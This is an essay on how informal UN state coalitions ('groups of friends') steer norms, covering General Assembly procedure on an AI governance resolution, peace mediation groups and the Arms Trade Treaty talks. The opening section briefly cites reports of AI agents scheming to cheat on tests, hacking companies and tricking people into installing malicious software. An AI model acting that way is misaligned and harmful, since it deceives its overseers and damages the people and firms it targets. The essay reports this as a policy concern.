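# How informal state coalitions at the United Nations steer the content of AI safety norms

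## How a UN text is made and where small groups of states come in

An informal coalition at the United Nations is a group of states that forms voluntarily, without a UN mandate, to influence a UN process. Many call themselves a "group of friends" of a mediator, a country or a theme, and usually have one or two chairs. The first well-known one supported the UN's mediation in El Salvador's civil war. Diplomats have since formed groups of friends on water, the safety of journalists and sexual harassment. The Universal Rights Group, a think tank, counted at least ten new groups in 2018 and 2019. Members hold side events, read out joint statements and lobby on draft resolutions. Often they want to establish a norm, meaning a shared expectation of how states or companies should behave, usually without legal force.

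By 2026 some governments wanted UN norms for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They worry about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means a person uses a capable model to do harm, such as engineering a pandemic. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* describes an appeal by more than 200 scientists, AI developers and former leaders that included engineered pandemics among the dangers it cited. Loss of control means a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot reliably stop it. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

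Later that month, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is posted on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They wanted companies to test models before release, governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution. That institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers an extra duty. They did not ask for a ban on any type of system. The signatories are an informal coalition, and their statement is not a UN text. The usual way to make it one is through the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote.

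### From a promise to a first draft

Resolution 79/325 is a good example to follow because the UN published a date for nearly every step. In this resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning …* (UN General Assembly, 2025), states created a 40-member Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They had decided to set up both bodies in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology (Digital Watch, *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*). They left the details for later.

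Every draft resolution needs an agenda item. Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann (2017) count more than 170 items, most of them recurring, in *The GA Handbook*, a manual that the Swiss mission in New York publishes for diplomats. The General Committee recommends whether each item goes to the plenary or to one of six Main Committees, which divide the work by subject (disarmament, economics, human rights and so on). Items almost never move afterwards. A state can propose a new item by letter, with an explanatory memorandum, but it is much simpler to submit a draft under an existing item. Resolution 79/325 went straight to the plenary under item 123, "Strengthening of the United Nations system".

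Where a draft is introduced affects who negotiates it and when. An AI text in the First Committee goes to diplomats who handle disarmament, and one in the Second Committee goes to those who handle economic questions. In the Main Committees, according to Ruder and colleagues, a sponsor usually submits the draft first and negotiates afterwards. In the plenary, negotiation normally comes first, so the text is mostly finished when it reaches the floor.

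Most drafts start with one government. The main sponsor, which can be one state or a few, writes and tables the draft and controls changes to it. Co-sponsors add their names in support and may be consulted on revisions. The United Nations' guide *Action Phase* describes groups of co-sponsors discussing which changes to accept. For Resolution 79/325, the President of the General Assembly instead appointed two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain, as co-facilitators, who run a negotiation and manage the draft on behalf of everyone. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025), dates the appointment to November 2024 and the first meeting to 17 January 2025.

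The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* gives a calendar of the drafting. The co-facilitators took written input from organisations in February, issued a paper of possible elements on 28 February, and published the zero draft, the first full text and the starting point for later changes, on 19 March. Delegations worked through it in five readings. Four numbered revisions followed between 15 May and 17 July.

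During readings of a draft, the person holding it often circulates a compilation text, which shows each proposed addition or deletion in square brackets beside the name of the state that wants it. Much of the bargaining happens in what diplomats call "informal informals", meetings that the main sponsor or a facilitator convenes without records or interpretation. When two sides cannot settle on new wording, they tend to use "agreed language", meaning wording from an earlier UN resolution, which states find hard to oppose because the Assembly has already accepted it.

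### Silence, consensus and the vote

Towards the end of negotiations, the holder of the draft may place it under a silence procedure, in which the text counts as accepted if no state objects by a set deadline. This gives governments a last chance to check the text. In 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates out of the hall, the Assembly also took formal decisions this way, according to a note circulated by its then President, Muhammad-Bande (2020).

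Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations on 4 June that they meant to start the silence procedure soon after one more round of comments, but they needed two more drafts first. On 17 July they sent out the fourth revision and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The smallest missions in New York have a single delegate, so a deadline of about a day favours states that have followed every meeting. At least one government probably objected, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), sent in August, came with a fifth revision whose file name is dated 1 August.

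The main sponsor then formally tables the draft. Under the United Nations' *Guidelines for the preparation, co-sponsorship and submission of proposals*, a delegation must give five working days' notice before the plenary considers a draft. Other states can sign on as co-sponsors until the draft is adopted. They can also table amendments, after which the sponsor can no longer withdraw the draft. Resolution 79/325 had no co-sponsors because the President tabled it, and the Assembly's practice allows none on a President's draft.

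The Assembly adopts a draft by consensus, meaning without a vote, unless a state asks for one. A single formal objection prevents consensus, so every delegation has something close to a veto and can agree not to object in exchange for changes to the text. According to the same United Nations guide, this power is limited because the holdout becomes isolated as others settle, and the sponsor can always call a vote and drop the concessions made to win consensus. States that obtained those concessions therefore have a reason to press the holdout to give way. On the day the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, it also held a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States. The text passed with only the United States voting against, according to a United Nations press release. In bodies that work only by consensus, such as the UN's expert groups on cyber security,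 the sponsor cannot threaten a vote, so a lone objector is far stronger.

A UN General Assembly resolution can pass with the votes of about a fifth of the membership. In a hypothetical vote on an AI incident reporting text, 40 states vote for, 30 vote against and 100 abstain. The text passes with 40 of 70 votes, or 57 per cent, because rule 86 of the Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* defines a majority as a majority of members "present and voting", and abstainers do not count as voting. Abstentions affect only the quorum, which requires at least 97 of the 193 members to be present for a decision. In this example, 170 are present.

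The same text would fail if it needed two thirds, since two thirds of 70 votes means at least 47. The two-thirds rule applies to "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security, budgetary questions, and the admission or expulsion of members. The Assembly can add further categories by a simple majority. Opponents of an AI resolution with a military side can therefore argue that it concerns peace and security. If they succeeded and 30 states voted against the resolution, its sponsors would need 60 votes instead of 31.

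Assembly resolutions are recommendations that create no legal duty, whether states adopt them by consensus or by vote, except for decisions on what states pay towards the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* gives this as a reason for seeking consensus, since governments are more likely to carry out what they have accepted. Agreed language from a consensus resolution also carries more weight in the next negotiation than language from a text that went to a vote. A sponsor with 40 certain votes may therefore sensibly prefer a weaker text that nobody opposes.

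### Where a small group can steer

A coalition of ten or twenty states will rarely win a vote by itself. It has a better chance to influence the text before the vote, through control over the agenda, drafting and membership.

Agenda control means influence over what states discuss and in which forum. The easiest tool to use is a sentence in an older text. Two commitments in the Global Digital Compact were enough to start the seven months of talks that led to resolution 79/325. States can also request a report from the Secretary-General, which UN practice treats as an implicit request to put the subject on a future agenda. Opponents can respond with a motion to adjourn debate on a draft, which any state can make. If a simple majority agrees, the draft is not considered again that session.

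Whoever holds the text controls the drafting. Whoever writes the zero draft chooses the headings, definitions and verbs, and everyone else then has to ask for changes and justify them. A delegation can win many small amendments and still end up with a document whose structure someone else chose. A main sponsor has no duty to be neutral, so it has a greater advantage than co-facilitators, who answer to the whole membership and lose its confidence if they favour one side.

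Membership control covers who sits on a body, who chairs it and who is invited. States dispute these choices even when the post looks procedural. Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records Russia's complaint in 2026 that a silence procedure, held before a new UN cyber body elected its chair, had denied other states the chance to nominate candidates. Russia also objected to letting that chair choose the co-facilitators.

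Informal coalitions are easily confused with other groupings that do some of these things. The five regional groups exist mainly to share out seats, and a state's place in one depends largely on geography. The G77 is a standing bloc of developing countries that negotiates on nearly every economic subject through one chair and never votes internally. Main Committees are organs of the Assembly, open to all members, with rules and meeting records. An informal coalition picks its own members and subject, and it can dissolve without telling anyone. Many fade away, as the Universal Rights Group concedes, but it still sees groups of friends as a way to democratise the UN because they let states without great power put a neglected issue on the agenda. That is partly right, but a group that chooses its own members can also shut out the states its proposals would affect most.

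### What counts as evidence

Describing these openings is much easier than showing that a coalition used one and that doing so changed the result.

Wording that appears first in a coalition's paper and then in a resolution is weak evidence of the coalition's influence, because delegates reuse agreed language as a safe choice and a phrase can pass from text to text with no coalition pushing it. Successive drafts of resolution 79/325 show that states weakened a commitment on AI governance twice, but not who insisted on the changes or whether they acted together. The third revision provided for a later Assembly resolution on AI governance. The fourth replaced that with negotiations on a "declaration reflecting common understandings". The adopted text provides only for input to a planned review of the Compact and to later talks. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and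 Global Dialogue* compares these versions and describes the clause in the third revision as contentious.

Sponsor lists name states, but they record support rather than authorship, and a state may sign a finished text as a courtesy. Published resolutions omit these lists, so a researcher has to look in the draft or the meeting record. Resolution 79/325 has no sponsor list.

Seat counts are hard to interpret. If six members of a coalition end up on a panel of 40, the coalition may have organised it, or the regional groups may have filled their allotted places with active countries that tend to join coalitions. Coalition membership is also hard to establish. ISHR's *Political and informal groups*, a training page from a human rights organisation, warns that no comprehensive list exists of the groups a given country has joined.

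Negotiators' accounts are the closest to the events but the least neutral. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the UN's special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 had heeded the Call for Control. Finland's president was one of the two leaders who issued the Call. Ranne may well be right, but governments have good reason to describe their own initiatives as successes.

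The case that a coalition influenced a text is stronger when the coalition's wording predates the draft and appears in no earlier resolution, its members wrote or sponsored the text, and a delegate from the other side admits giving way. Even then, a powerful state outside the coalition may already have wanted the same wording.

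## Peace mediation, 1989 to 2025: groups of friends are invented, copied and turned to writing norms

Groups of friends began with a meeting in December 1989 that the UN kept quiet for years. Álvaro de Soto, an aide to Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, flew to Montreal to see leaders of the FMLN, the guerrilla movement fighting the government of El Salvador. They met at the headquarters of the UN's civil aviation agency because the guerrillas could not get American visas. The guerrillas were considering UN mediation, but they feared that the Security Council would put pressure on the mediator because the United States, the Salvadoran government's ally, had a permanent seat there.

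De Soto took his answer from ordinary committee practice, as he explained in Yale-UN Oral History's *Alvaro de Soto* (1996). When a UN committee deadlocks, its chair sometimes calls a few delegations together as "friends of the chairman". The meeting commits nobody to anything, and the chair can pick the governments that any deal will need, whereas formal UN bodies have to share out seats by region. De Soto thought the Secretary-General could do the same.

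### El Salvador: four friends and a conductor

Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela became the friends. All four had relations with the government and contacts with the FMLN guerrillas. The Nordic countries helped discreetly, because they had some influence with the FMLN. De Soto put the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba in a separate category of countries that had taken sides but whose cooperation he needed.

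De Soto said that the four had no stake in the outcome, which is a slight overstatement. Jorge Montaño, then Mexico's ambassador to the UN, recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Jorge Montano* (1999) that growing numbers of refugees from the war were crossing into Mexico and that his government saw this as a matter of national security. Mexico also let the FMLN keep an office in its capital, and Colombia had guerrillas of its own. But none of the four needed one side to win, and they cared more about ending the war than about the terms of the peace.

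Early in 1990 de Soto spent two months shuttling between the parties to agree on rules for the talks. One rule let the Secretary-General consult any government he chose, so that de Soto could use the friends openly. De Soto consulted them one at a time for more than a year and began meeting them as a group only in about April 1991. He called the arrangement "a quintet with a very authoritarian conductor". Mexico hosted most of the talks and paid for many of them. Venezuela's president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, would telephone guerrilla leaders and summon them to Caracas, or berate El Salvador's president, using talking points that de Soto had drafted.

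According to the Secretary-General's progress report, *The Situation in Central America* (United Nations, 1991), the parties signed an agreement on human rights in July 1990 and then got stuck on the future of the army. That October they asked de Soto to make his own proposals. In April 1991 they agreed to place the army under civilian authority, create a new civilian police force and set up a truth commission. The ceasefire was harder to settle. Under the agreed sequence it would come before open-ended talks on everything else, so the guerrillas insisted on keeping their military strength during it, and the government refused.

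In July 1991, at a summit in Guadalajara, Mexico, Pérez de Cuéllar met the leaders of the four friends and, separately, El Salvador's president, Alfredo Cristiani, and the guerrilla command. They discussed settling every issue before the ceasefire instead of after it. In New York that September, both sides signed an agreement to do so. Pérez de Cuéllar did not record whose idea it was, but the four leaders had publicly backed his efforts at Guadalajara. A Security Council draft from that autumn, published by the United Nations (1991), credits the four by name with advancing the peace process.

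Pérez de Cuéllar's term ended at midnight on 31 December 1991, and by the last week the talks were close to failing. The four ambassadors went to his office without an appointment and told him he had to step in himself. Montaño threatened to hold a press conference if he refused. The friends then went back and forth between Cristiani's hotel and the guerrillas' apartments near the UN. The two sides signed around midnight on the 31st, though Montaño remembered one minute before and Venezuela's ambassador, Diego Arria, 15 minutes after. The full peace agreement followed in Mexico on 16 January 1992.

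The friends' changes mostly made the army and police reforms easier for the government to carry out. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Dr. Diego Arria* (1997), Arria said the UN team's plan for the police would have left the country without a police force for a time, and that the friends offered their own ideas on the extent and dates of the army reforms. They thought the UN was asking too much of Cristiani, who had to face his officers at home. The friends did not devise the central bargain. Interviewed for Accord's *Harnessing incentives for peace* (2008), de Soto said he had told the guerrillas he could get them part of the reforms they wanted, and had told the government that accepting reforms would end the war for good.

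The United States joined late, and the group became known as the "four plus one". Montaño said that none of the four had real influence over the Salvadoran government or army. When talks stalled over the police or guarantees for former guerrillas, the four asked Washington to send someone. It sometimes sent people as senior as Colin Powell, then the top US military officer, for a few hours. Arria said that the United States had "clinched the deal".

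These are participants' memories, recorded several years later, and they disagree. De Soto remembered the friends as disciplined and mostly following his guidance. Arria remembered them becoming negotiators themselves and pushing the Secretary-General away from his own team's advice. Both may be right, de Soto about 1990 and Arria about the final weeks. The accounts fit together best if the friends sped up the deal and softened the timetable for reform, while de Soto designed the deal and the United States got the army to accept it.

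### The copies

Other mediators and governments quickly copied the idea. Teresa Whitfield's *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking in a Multipolar World* (2025) counts four friends, contact groups and similar bodies in 1990 and more than thirty by 2009. Few of the later groups had someone directing their work.

Guatemala's group of friends nearly went wrong over its name. The presidents of Mexico, Venezuela and Colombia agreed to send their ambassadors as friends of the president of Guatemala, a party to the country's war. Arria, one of the ambassadors, saw the problem as soon as they met the president. The ambassadors borrowed a small plane from him, flew to Mexico City the same day and sat with the guerrillas until the early hours, explaining that they were friends of the peace process. They did not ask their own presidents first. Norway, which the guerrillas trusted, and the United States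 joined later, and the group supported the UN's mediation until the parties reached agreement in 1996.

The friends had direct stakes in Haiti, where the army overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in September 1991. Under the next Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the friends were Canada, France, the United States and Venezuela, and all of them except Canada sat on the Security Council in 1992 and 1993. The United States wanted to stop Haitian refugees from reaching Florida. Arria said yes when asked whether the friends wrote most of the Council's draft resolutions on Haiti. Many Latin American governments objected that a coup was an internal matter, or at most one for the regional Organization of American States (OAS). Arria kept his plans from Venezuela's own ambassador to the OAS. An hour before taking a sanctions text to the Council, Arria told him that nothing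 special was happening.

The sanctions helped bring the coup leaders to talks, but Aristide returned only in 1994, behind a US-led military force. The friends went on drafting, and in the Assembly's 1996–97 session they acted as a main sponsor of a resolution on Haiti. A United Nations meeting record shows that Venezuela introduced it on the group's behalf and that 19 more states, including Haiti, added their names. The group later changed several times, and a wider version helped Haiti hold credible elections in 2006 before shrinking to the main donors. Haiti's crisis outlasted every version of the group, and in July 2025 the head of the OAS convened a new Group of Friends of Haiti, which MercoPress' *Group of Friends of Haiti discusses next steps at OAS* (2025) describes as an informal platform for sharing information.

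The group of friends for Georgia, which dealt with the breakaway region of Abkhazia, included Russia. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States leaned towards Georgia, and Russia towards Abkhazia, so the group was divided along the same lines as the conflict it was supposed to help settle. It still kept tight control of what the Security Council wrote on Georgia. The group and the UN-led talks both collapsed in 2008, when Russia invaded Georgia.

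The friends of Western Sahara controlled the Council's drafting in the same way and made no more progress. Morocco claims the territory, while the UN's stated aim is self-determination for its people. The long-term members were France, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, and several of them, France above all, supported Moroccan positions. Whitfield links this to years of stasis in the Council. The dispute was still unsettled when her review came out in May 2025.

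Drafting, one of the openings for small groups described in the previous section, can work against change, as these two cases show. If a group controls the text but cannot agree on an outcome, the easiest thing to write is a renewal of what already exists, which suits whichever side is content to wait.

Direct stakes did not always have this effect. In 1999 Australia, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States formed a core group on East Timor, which was about to vote on its future after more than two decades of Indonesian rule. Australia, a near neighbour, had obvious interests there, but all the members wanted the vote to go ahead, and when violence followed, they steered the Council's response.

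### When groups help, and whether they matter

Whitfield argues that the usefulness of a group of friends depends first on what the parties are fighting over, and also on whether the region wants peace, whether a mediator is clearly in charge, who the members are and what they want, how the parties see them, and when the group forms. Whitfield's chapter *Good offices and "groups of friends"* (2007) describes a group as an auxiliary device that cannot overcome conditions hostile to a settlement. Members who put their own influence first can also make the Secretary-General's job harder.

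The cases above fit Whitfield's account well. El Salvador had a strong mediator, cooperative neighbours and friends whom both sides would talk to. Georgia lacked a cooperative neighbour, and Western Sahara's group lacked members who agreed with the UN's goal. Some of this fit is to be expected, because Whitfield drew the account from these same wars.

There is a good deal of truth in the stronger objection that friends form where peace is already near, and so get credit for settlements that would have come anyway. Montaño said that by 1990 it was clear nobody would win in El Salvador, that Soviet support for the guerrillas was running out and that Washington had told Cristiani it could not fund the army indefinitely. Whitfield also notes that friends were generally absent where the major powers had direct interests, as in the Balkans and the Middle East, so the hardest wars were handled elsewhere.

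Georgia and Western Sahara count against the strong version of this argument, since groups formed there when no settlement was in sight. But those groups also failed, which supports the sceptic's underlying point that conditions matter more than friends. The case for the friends then rests on timing. In the last days of December 1991, Arria told the guerrillas that under a new Secretary-General they would fall to number 27 or 46 on the UN's list of priorities. Montaño told both sides that the new Secretary-General would want to reopen everything, and later admitted that he "was really clearly lying". Arria believed that if Pérez de Cuéllar had had another year in office, the talks would have lasted through 1992. If that is right, the friends may have saved El Salvador some months of war. Nobody can test this claim, but it is more believable than the claim that the friends made the peace.

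Jochen Prantl (2005), in *Informal Groups of States and the UN Security Council*, looked at the same groups from the Council's side. The Council has few seats and often cannot agree on a response to a crisis. Informal groups let states work around these constraints, and give countries with a stake in a conflict a voice they would otherwise lack. Prantl argued that, as a result, groups of states increasingly solve the diplomatic problem and the Council makes the solution legitimate.

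El Salvador nearly fits the pattern in which an informal group solves the problem and the Council supplies legitimacy. The mediator and the friends worked outside the Council, which in May 1991 set up a mission to verify whatever the parties agreed. In Haiti the Council contributed much more than legitimacy. Arria took the matter there because the Council could impose sanctions with a force that the OAS lacked. In Georgia and Western Sahara the groups took over drafting from the Council but solved nothing.

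The Council can also refuse to approve a solution worked out elsewhere, as happened over Kosovo. From 1994 six powers, France, Germany, Italy, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, ran much of the diplomacy over the former Yugoslavia through a Contact Group that worked independently of the Council. During the Kosovo crisis of 1999 the Western members carried on without Russia. In 2007 divisions in the Council blocked former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari's plan for Kosovo's supervised independence, and Kosovo declared independence unilaterally the next year. Prantl's division of labour holds as long as no permanent member opposes the solution. A small group that takes its text to the General Assembly avoids the veto but cannot get binding sanctions there.

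### From wars to themes

By the 2000s many new groups formed to get a particular subject into UN texts rather than to mediate a war. The Universal Rights Group, a think tank, describes friends turning from confidants of the Secretary-General into lobbyists. It suggests that the older kind of group lost force because the permanent members of the Security Council got used to the model and learned how to counter it. Canada founded one of the best-known thematic groups in 2005, the friends of the "responsibility to protect", the principle that governments must shield people from genocide and other mass atrocities. The think tank credits that group with helping to make the principle a regular part of UN debate.

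Mediation itself became one of these themes. In 2010 Türkiye and Finland, whose president would help issue the Call for Control in 2026, launched a Group of Friends of Mediation. The next year the General Assembly adopted resolution 65/283 on strengthening the role of mediation, in which it asked the Secretary-General to prepare guidance for mediators. The guidance, published in 2012, sets out principles such as the consent of the parties, the mediator's impartiality and the inclusion of people beyond the armed sides.

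The friends' success here was mainly procedural. They obtained a resolution that had the Secretariat write a document. They deserve less credit for the principles, because UN mediators had worked by consent and impartiality for decades, and de Soto's rules for the Salvadoran talks already depended on both. But the whole membership had now asked for such principles in a text adopted by consensus, so later resolutions on mediation had agreed language to start from. This was a fair result for a group with no power over any particular war, and it required no government to give anything up.

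### Friends of the protection of civilians

A thematic group's work is harder when its subject places a burden on some of its members. *With Friends Like These* (Holder 2023), written for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons, examines one such case, the Group of Friends of the Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict. The group dates from 2007 and had 27 members at the time of the study, 18 of them European or North American. It had never published a mission statement or a plan, so Holder worked from about a decade of its joint statements to the Security Council's open debates on protecting civilians. He applied a modest standard, checking whether the group took up the issues that the Secretary-General raised in his reports on the subject. He also compared the statements with those of the Red Cross and individual governments.

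The Secretary-General had raised the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities since 2009, and from 2012 he called on warring parties not to use those with wide-area effects in densely populated places. The friends first used the words "explosive weapons" in a statement in 2020. Ireland was by then leading talks on a political declaration about these weapons, and the friends took "note" of the consultations. They also described the planned text as one on urban warfare in general, although most of the states negotiating it had already settled on explosive weapons as the subject. After the declaration opened for endorsement in November 2022, 24 of the group's 27 members endorsed it, all but Bangladesh, Poland and Ukraine. But the group's 2023 statement only noted its adoption.

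The other test was arms transfers. The Secretary-General had linked irresponsible arms sales to civilian deaths for years, but the friends had never mentioned the link. The group included twelve of the world's twenty largest arms exporters, which together accounted for 29.8 per cent of global arms exports between 2018 and 2022. Several members, including Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kuwait and Ukraine, had not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty.

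Holder's explanation is that a group that speaks only by consensus will take the position of its most cautious member. Some direct evidence supports this. Documents that Article 36 obtained from the British government show that in 2012 the Foreign Office warned its diplomats against language implying that air strikes or heavy artillery were less accurate than other weapons. According to reports that Holder cites, British diplomats then blocked mention of the issue in the friends' statements. The joint position therefore served the United Kingdom better than a national statement would have, because it made a British objection look like a general lack of interest.

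Holder could see what the friends said but not how they negotiated it, and one documented episode is weak evidence of a general pattern. Article 36 was an interested party, since it coordinates the network of campaigners that pressed for the explosive weapons declaration. Holder also chose two subjects on which some members had strong reasons to keep quiet, so the findings are a poor guide to the group's record on subjects like humanitarian access, where members had no such reasons.

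Even with those reservations, the eleven-year gap between the Secretary-General's first mention of explosive weapons and the group's is hard to explain away. Membership did not stop several states, Norway among them, from speaking openly about the problem in their own names during that time. Ireland and Austria, both members, did much of the work on the declaration, but in a separate process where the group's most reluctant members could not hold up the text.

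### Friends among rivals

By 2025 Whitfield, who had studied these groups for nearly two decades, no longer expected the Salvadoran model to work often. Her May 2025 review draws on interviews with about 75 current and former officials. It covers groups of friends, contact groups (in which interested powers lead the diplomacy themselves) and smaller formats such as troikas and quads. She writes that a stable group of friends under a single mediator is now "almost never possible". The permanent members of the Security Council are at odds, regional powers run their own mediations, and some of the states offering to make peace are arming one side.

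Sudan is her fullest example. After protests brought down Omar al-Bashir in 2019, the United States convened the first meeting of the Friends of Sudan to support a civilian government. A troika (Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States) was already involved, and a quad of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States soon met on Sudan too. The UN, the African Union and a regional body for East Africa later formed their own mechanism. These groups overlapped, and the Gulf states kept their private ties with the two generals who went to war with each other in April 2023. More groups followed, and one planning retreat for mediators in 2024 drew 32 governments and organisations. In April 2025 a conference in London failed to set up a contact group for ceasefire talks because Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could not agree on the wording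 of a communiqué.

Whitfield still sees uses for small groups. They can coordinate support for a peace process, share information and sometimes bring together governments that have trouble meeting one to one. They work best where neighbouring states are supportive, as in the southern Philippines and Mozambique. In some cases, she argues, it is better not to form a group. Colombia's talks with the FARC guerrillas, which led to a peace agreement in 2016, succeeded after a decision not to convene a group of friends. Instead, a few states took defined roles as guarantors or accompanying countries.

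Rival camps have also adopted the "group of friends" label. China, Iran, North Korea and Russia belong to a Group of Friends in Defense of the UN Charter, formed in 2021, and in September 2024 Brazil and China set up a Group of Friends for Peace on the war in Ukraine. The label therefore does not indicate whether a coalition's members are neutral.

Membership remains the hardest choice, because small groups can act more easily but large ones look more legitimate. Whitfield suggests putting a small core inside a wide group, and names East Timor and the Friends of Sudan among the examples. Sudan is an awkward example because its core group, which included European and Gulf states, the United States and the World Bank, had no African member after the first few meetings.

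## Small arms, 1997 to 2026: a few sponsors get a treaty, and the big exporters shape its terms

The friends of civilians kept arms sales out of their joint statements, but for some of that time one member, the United Kingdom, was working with six other governments on a treaty on the subject. They started from a much weaker 2001 agreement, and in April 2013 they got the General Assembly to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty. It contained the first binding UN rules on transfers of conventional weapons, such as pistols, tanks and warships, but not nuclear, chemical or biological arms.

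### The Programme of Action, 2001

Small arms are weapons that one person or a small crew can carry and fire, from revolvers to portable missile launchers. Panels of government experts reported to the UN on them in 1997 and 1999, and in December 1999 the Assembly decided to hold a conference on the illegal trade. Delegates met in New York in July 2001 to negotiate, by consensus, a Programme of Action, a voluntary plan for states to pass laws on small arms and cooperate against trafficking.

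Many African and Latin American governments wanted tougher, binding measures, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Fall 2001 Update*. Some of them, along with members of the European Union, also wanted to ban sales to non-state groups such as rebel armies. On the conference's first day, John Bolton, who led the US delegation, said the United States would not support language that conflicted with Americans' constitutional right to bear arms, or that stopped governments from supplying rebels who were defending themselves. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Small Arms Conference Approves Modest Plan*, US pressure got both kinds of provision removed from the draft.

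Other delegations later softened their hard positions, but the United States did not. Its only concession, according to a separate analysis by the Arms Control Association, was to accept a later review conference. The Bush administration wanted no wording that others could use to call for changes in American law or policy, even in a non-binding plan. China, like the United States, opposed a broad ban on sales to non-state groups.

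Delegates settled everything except the limits on civilian ownership and on transfers to non-state groups, and the conference ran a day over. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament think tank, the African delegations agreed on the morning of Saturday 21 July to drop both clauses in exchange for a strong closing statement by the conference president, Camilo Reyes of Colombia, about what had happened. The conference adopted the text that afternoon.

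This was a poor trade for anyone who cared about the wording, because the statement recorded the disagreement but created no agreed language on either point. The United States could accept having no Programme of Action, but African governments had more to lose if the talks ended without one.

The United States did not cause every gap. Small Arms Survey (2002), a research project in Geneva, listed several other omissions, including export criteria, openness about the legal trade, and talks on tracing weapons and on brokering (arranging arms deals between other parties). States later returned to some of these subjects, agreeing on a non-binding tracing instrument in 2005 and making export criteria the core of the Arms Trade Treaty.

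### Seven authors and a small first request

Campaigners had the idea for a treaty before any government took it up. In 1997 Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, and other Nobel peace laureates published a code of conduct on arms sales. It would in effect have put an arms embargo on any country that failed one of its tests on democracy, human rights or openness about military spending, and this proved too ambitious. In 2001 a group of NGOs circulated a version based on states' existing duties under international law. In 2003 Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of small arms groups launched the Control Arms campaign. But according to Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground* (2014), the idea gained support among states only when Costa Rica and the United Kingdom began promoting it. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, endorsed it in September 2004.

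The United Kingdom first tried the small arms process, leading a call for common guidelines on small arms transfers when states met in June and July 2006 to review the Programme of Action. Kenya also submitted a paper, but the meeting made no progress. Holtom and Wezeman's *Towards an arms trade treaty* contrasts this failure with what happened in the General Assembly that October, when seven states submitted a wider proposal covering all conventional arms. Unlike at the review meeting, a single objector could not block it.

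The seven were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, and diplomats called them the "co-authors". How they chose one another is unclear. Costa Rica had Arias's code behind it, and Kenya and the United Kingdom had just worked on transfers at the review conference, but the other four are harder to explain. The group drew on four of the UN's five regional groups, all but Eastern Europe, and only the United Kingdom had been among the six largest arms suppliers of the mid-1990s. The UK government's *Arms Trade Treaty*, a news story from July 2012, presents this "eclectic group" as proof of broad support, and the seven may well have been chosen for that breadth.

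Their first proposals were modest, and a government could support them all without accepting a treaty. They asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on whether a treaty was feasible and what it should cover, and to appoint an expert group for 2008. They also added a new item to the Assembly's agenda for the following year, which guaranteed the subject another hearing.

On 26 October 2006, 139 states in the First Committee voted for the draft, about two dozen abstained and only the United States voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Treaty Effort Endorsed*. China and Russia abstained. The plenary vote on 6 December was 153 to 1, with 24 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. An American official boasted that no other government had shown "the gumption to vote no". The United States argued that talks would be slow and expensive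 and would settle on the lowest common denominator, so that countries with poor export controls could meet a weak standard and resist pressure to do better. British officials agreed that a weak treaty would have little value, but thought they could get a strong one.

About 100 governments sent in their views in 2007. Experts from 28 countries met three times in 2008 and recommended further discussion in an open-ended working group, which met twice in 2009. Peter Woolcott, who presided over the final negotiations, wrote in *Arms Trade Treaty* (2014) that the working group's report made no recommendations. The Assembly still decided in December 2009 to negotiate a treaty.

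The seven also benefited from the choice of chairs. Roberto García Moritán of Argentina chaired the expert group and the working group, then presided over the 2012 conference. Woolcott, Australia's disarmament ambassador, presided over the final conference in 2013. A chair is supposed to serve everyone, and nothing suggests that either man abused the role. But both came from governments that wanted a treaty, and both wrote the drafts that delegations debated.

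### The price of American support, 2009

The United States voted against the sponsors again in 2008. After the change of administration in Washington, it was willing to take part if the conference decided by consensus. The Assembly accepted this condition in resolution 64/48 of December 2009, which scheduled four weeks of talks for 2012 "on the basis of consensus". The Arms Control Association's *How to Reach Consensus on an Arms Trade Treaty* describes the rule as critical to winning American support, and American engagement as vital because the United States was the largest exporter. Some long-standing advocates thought this conceded too much, since the rule let any state stall the talks or dilute the text.

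A treaty on arms sales without the biggest seller would leave out much of the trade. But the sponsors had left a consensus forum in 2006 partly because it was making no progress, and three years later they put their treaty under the same consensus rule. That rule has also governed the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

The July 2012 conference lost almost two days to a dispute over the status of the Holy See and Palestine. García Moritán presented a full draft on 26 July, one day before the end. Some delegations asked for more time, and the conference closed without a treaty.

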